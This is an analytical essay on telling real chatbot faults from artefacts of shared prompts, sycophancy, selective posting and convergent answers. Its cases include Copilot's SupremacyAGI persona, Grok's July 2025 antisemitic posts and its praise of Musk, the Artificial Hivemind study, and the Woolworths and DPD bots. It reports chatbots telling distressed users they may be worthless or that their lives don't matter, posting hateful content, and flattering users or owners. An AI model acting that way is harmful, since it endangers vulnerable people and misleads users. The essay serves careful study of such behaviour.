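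Colin Fraser, a data scientist in Vancouver, disagreed, but he had used a different prompt. He had asked Copilot whether he should end it all. Copilot first told him that he had a lot to live for, then suggested that he might not be a valuable or worthy person and ended with a devil emoji. Fraser said there was nothing "particularly sneaky or tricky" about how he got this reply. Another user, who claimed to have post-traumatic stress disorder, asked Copilot to leave out emojis because they caused extreme pain. Copilot kept using them and wrote that it didn't care whether the user lived or died.

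Microsoft's explanation fits the SupremacyAGI text well. It fits Fraser's question poorly, because his prompt mentioned suicide but gave Copilot no hostile character to adopt. The emoji request may have been a deliberate test, but it didn't ask for cruelty either. These cases suggest that Copilot sometimes became hostile without much encouragement, though one exchange from each user can't establish how often. Measuring that would require putting many differently worded messages from distressed users into new chats and counting the hostile replies.

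Later summaries made the behaviour look more uniform by merging the cases. The AI-written summary in OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Exploit Causes Threatening and Manipulative Responses* (2024), an entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes threats against users with post-traumatic stress disorder to the godlike persona. But in the exchange that Davalos and Bass quote, the chatbot calls itself Copilot and does not mention SupremacyAGI.

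A tester could learn more by keeping the structure of the shared text but replacing the persona with a gentle one, such as a chatbot called TeatimeAGI that users are legally required to offer biscuits. If Copilot took on that character and politely asked for biscuits, the shared text probably accounted for most of what people saw. If it still threatened users, the hostility must have come from Copilot.

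### Agreeing and playing along

A model may accept a false premise because it treats the conversation as a game. Another possible cause is *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear, even when it is false. Training on people's preferences could encourage this if people tend to prefer replies that agree with them.

Role-play and sycophancy can produce the same screenshot, but a follow-up question may separate them. If the user seriously asks whether the law exists, a model that was role-playing should stop pretending, whereas a sycophantic one may keep agreeing for as long as the user seems to believe it. Giant Freakin Robot's *Microsoft AI Has Godlike Alternate Personality According To Users* reports that Copilot, asked about SupremacyAGI after Microsoft had apparently patched the prompt, called its earlier answers a "playful exploration". This is only weak evidence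 of role-play, because a model in a new chat has no special insight into why it gave its answers in an old one. Copilot can also search the web, so news coverage may have influenced its answer.

A model is probably most likely to agree with a claim it can't check, such as the false memories in the experiment by Hu and colleagues. A claim that a company has just renamed its chatbot is also hard to check, because the change could have happened after the model's training ended.

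Sycophancy can make a chatbot look as if it holds a firm opinion. If fans of a film ask whether it is a masterpiece, a sycophantic chatbot will agree with each of them, and their screenshots will match. People who hated the film could collect equally consistent screenshots of the opposite verdict. The simplest test is to reverse the opinion in the question. If the chatbot's answer also reverses, the screenshots mostly reflect what the users already believed.

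### One set of instructions for everybody

In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic comments on X and invoked Hitler. xAI traced the behaviour to an update. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the update was live for 16 hours and mistakenly restored some old system instructions. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), xAI said it used "multiple ablations and experiments" to find the lines responsible. It singled out three instructions. The first was not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, the second was to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in the reply, and the third was to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging.

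xAI said that these lines led Grok to set aside its core values in order to be engaging, as Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reports. The update also made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones, according to the company's apology as the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre reproduces it. On this account, Grok resembled the posts it answered because its instructions told it to match them.

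Elon Musk, who owns xAI, had said more simply that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts", which puts more responsibility on users than the company's later account does. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, points instead to xAI's change a few days earlier to Grok's public instructions, which told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Czopek also thinks Grok's training and the material it draws on probably contributed. xAI described the faulty update as "independent of the underlying language model".

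That claim is true of the code but doesn't rule out the model as a cause, because instructions affect replies only through the model. Separating the causes would require testing Grok on hostile and neutral posts, with and without the three lines. If it wrote hateful replies only to hostile posts and only with the lines present, xAI's explanation would be largely right. Hateful replies to neutral posts would point to a broader problem. Repeating the test without the line about political incorrectness would check Czopek's explanation, and giving the same instructions to other companies' models would help measure the effect of Grok's training.

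Grok had the same instructions for everyone who used it on X during those 16 hours. A thousand hateful replies were therefore strong evidence about the product that day, but they were not a thousand independent observations of the model, because they had a common cause. Someone who tried to reproduce them a week later would probably have failed, even with the original posts.

### Grok's praise of Musk

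In November 2025, users asked Grok to compare Elon Musk with famous people. Briefly's *Grok insisted that Elon Musk is more fit* quotes a reply in which Grok judged Musk fitter overall than the basketball player LeBron James. *Grok's Elon Musk worship is getting weird* reports that other users got it to call him funnier than Jerry Seinfeld and better at resurrection than Jesus. Musk wrote on X that Grok had been "unfortunately manipulated by adversarial prompting into saying absurdly positive things about me".

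Journalists doubted Musk's claim that adversarial prompting caused Grok's praise of him. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* noted that he hadn't explained how seemingly straightforward questions could be adversarial. The Daily Beast reported that many of the prompts were open-ended and that Grok seemed to praise Musk without encouragement.

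Musk's account has some support. Salon (2025) describes the questions as becoming vulgar and increasingly ludicrous, and eWeek's *Elon Musk Tops Every Grok Matchup, No Matter the Prompt* (2025) cites a report that users were baiting the bot. People who had seen the early replies knew what sort of question would get a funny reply. This explains why the later answers were so absurd, but not why Grok initially chose Musk over James, since that question didn't favour either man.

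A shared model version is another possible explanation. Complex's *Grok Glazingly Argues Elon Musk Is More Fit Than LeBron James* notes that the posts began days after xAI released Grok 4.1. The timing alone doesn't show that the new version was responsible, because xAI could have changed the instructions at the same time.

Nearly all the comparisons named Musk, so they don't show whether Grok favoured him in particular or tended to flatter anyone the user seemed interested in. A tester could replace him with another billionaire, reverse the order of the two names, and ask who the fittest public figures are without naming anyone. Asking other chatbots the same questions would show whether the wording was leading. If only Grok chose Musk, and did so in either order, the fault would lie in Grok. The tester would then need to run the earlier version of Grok with the same instructions to tell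 whether the update had caused the fault.

### Which replies people see

Most people who paste a prompt and get a dull answer don't post it, so an unusual reply can look normal even if no one is lying.

A reported success is stronger evidence if the person would also have reported a failure. Even then, a single success on the first try, like the one with Rufus, rules out only success rates below about 5 percent by the standard used for repeated trials, so it is useful mainly alongside other independent attempts.

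Grok's replies on X are unusual because they are public, so a researcher could in principle collect every reply that compared Musk with somebody else during those days and count how often he won, instead of relying on what users chose to share. But companies can remove replies. xAI said in July that it was deleting Grok's offensive posts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025), and in November Engadget reported that the company seemed to be deleting the most embarrassing praise. There are good reasons to delete hateful posts, but a count made after the deletions will include too few of the worst replies.

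### Similar answers to open questions

Answers may match without a leading prompt or selective posting because models often give the same answer anyway. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 100 open-ended requests from real users, such as requests for a motto or a product description. The study focused on 25 models and collected 50 replies from each model to each request, at a temperature of 1. A separate program turned each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the researchers measured how similar the lists were, with a score near 1 meaning nearly the same content.

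When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its replies had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. The average similarity between different models' replies ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Some replies matched word for word. Two versions of Qwen wrote the same nine-word motto for a self-help page, and DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used several of the same phrases to advertise phone cases.

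*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these scores exaggerate the similarity. Jiang and colleagues used pairs of replies to unrelated requests as their reference point, and such replies naturally have little in common. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues compared replies that answered the same request with different ideas.

| Replies compared | Similarity |
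|---|---|
| To unrelated requests | Median about 0.11 |
| To the same request, with different ideas | Median 0.70 to 0.72; 20% to 32% of pairs above 0.8 |
| To the same request, from different models | Average 0.71 to 0.82 |
| To the same request, from one model | Average above 0.8 in 79% of cases |

Two replies can therefore score about 0.7 because they answer the same request, even if their ideas differ. The lowest averages between models are barely above that. There is still a real effect, since pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their reference pairs only indicate the scale and aren't a matched baseline. Neither study compared the models with people answering the same requests, so it's unclear whether models repeat one another more than people do.

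The two teams also disagree about one example. Jiang and colleagues asked for a metaphor about time and saw two main groups of replies, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the request 50 times on each of 15 newer models and had another model label what each reply compared time to. They found a river in 80.5 percent of the 750 replies, a sculptor in 18.4 percent, a pickpocket in 16.4 percent and a weaver in 13.6 percent. The percentages total more than 100 because some replies offered several metaphors.

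To measure variety, the critics calculated an effective number of comparisons,

*N* = exp(−Σᵢ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ),

where *p*ᵢ is the share of comparison *i*. Two equally common comparisons give *N* = 2. One with a share of 90 percent and ten with 1 percent each give only 1.7, even though there are eleven in all. The actual replies had an *N* of 6.2, but this fell to 1.9 among the 617 replies that settled on a single metaphor. Much of the variety came from five models that liked to offer a menu.

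The critics found that the river was even more common than originally described. Of the 2,150 replies that the original team shared with them, 90.2 percent used a river and only 3.3 percent used weaving. Even at the lower figure of 80.5 percent, five people who each asked a randomly chosen model would all get a river about a third of the time. They might easily conclude that a shared prompt had carried over from one chatbot to another, when each chatbot would probably have given that answer to any request for a metaphor about time. But time was among the least varied of the twelve topics tested, so other subjects should produce fewer coincidences. Replies also varied more when prompts asked for more variety.

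How uniform a chatbot appears also depends on what people compare. Carney's *Do Ya Know?*, a marketing newsletter, describes an experiment in which the research company SparkToro collected nearly 3,000 replies to requests for brand or product recommendations. Identical prompts produced the same list less than 1 percent of the time, yet certain brands kept appearing. The chatbot would therefore look much more consistent if people posted only the most frequent brand than if they posted full lists.

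### When the recurring behaviour is a real fault

Companies still can't dismiss every embarrassing screenshot, because some show real and repeatable faults. In February 2026, customers of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths independently found that its assistant, Olive, would start talking about its mother and family troubles. CX Foundation reports that this happened without any prompting and that several Reddit users shared examples. Woolworths said the cause was probably a part of the script meant to make Olive more personable, and removed it. Asking Olive ordinary delivery questions with and without that part of the script would be enough to confirm the cause.

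A fault can be real even if it takes a leading prompt to reveal it. In January 2024, Ashley Beauchamp asked the parcel company DPD's chatbot to swear and to write a poem about how bad the company was, and it did both. Because Beauchamp asked for the poem, its content doesn't show what the bot told other customers about DPD. But a customer-service bot shouldn't swear on request. DPD blamed a faulty system update and changed the bot. To check that explanation, DPD could have sent the same requests to the versions from before and after the update. Rewording the requests would have shown whether the bot would swear for anybody who asked or only for someone who used Beauchamp's wording.

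Similarly, the SupremacyAGI screenshots support the claim that in late February 2024 Copilot could readily turn threatening when a message assumed it had a domineering persona, but not the claim that it secretly wanted people to worship it. Microsoft had good reason to fix this, since people in distress also write messages with false or frightening assumptions. A month later, Fortune (2024) reported that the company was introducing defences to spot suspicious inputs and block them in real time. Such a filter may stop the shared text, but it might not have flagged Fraser's question, which contained no trick.
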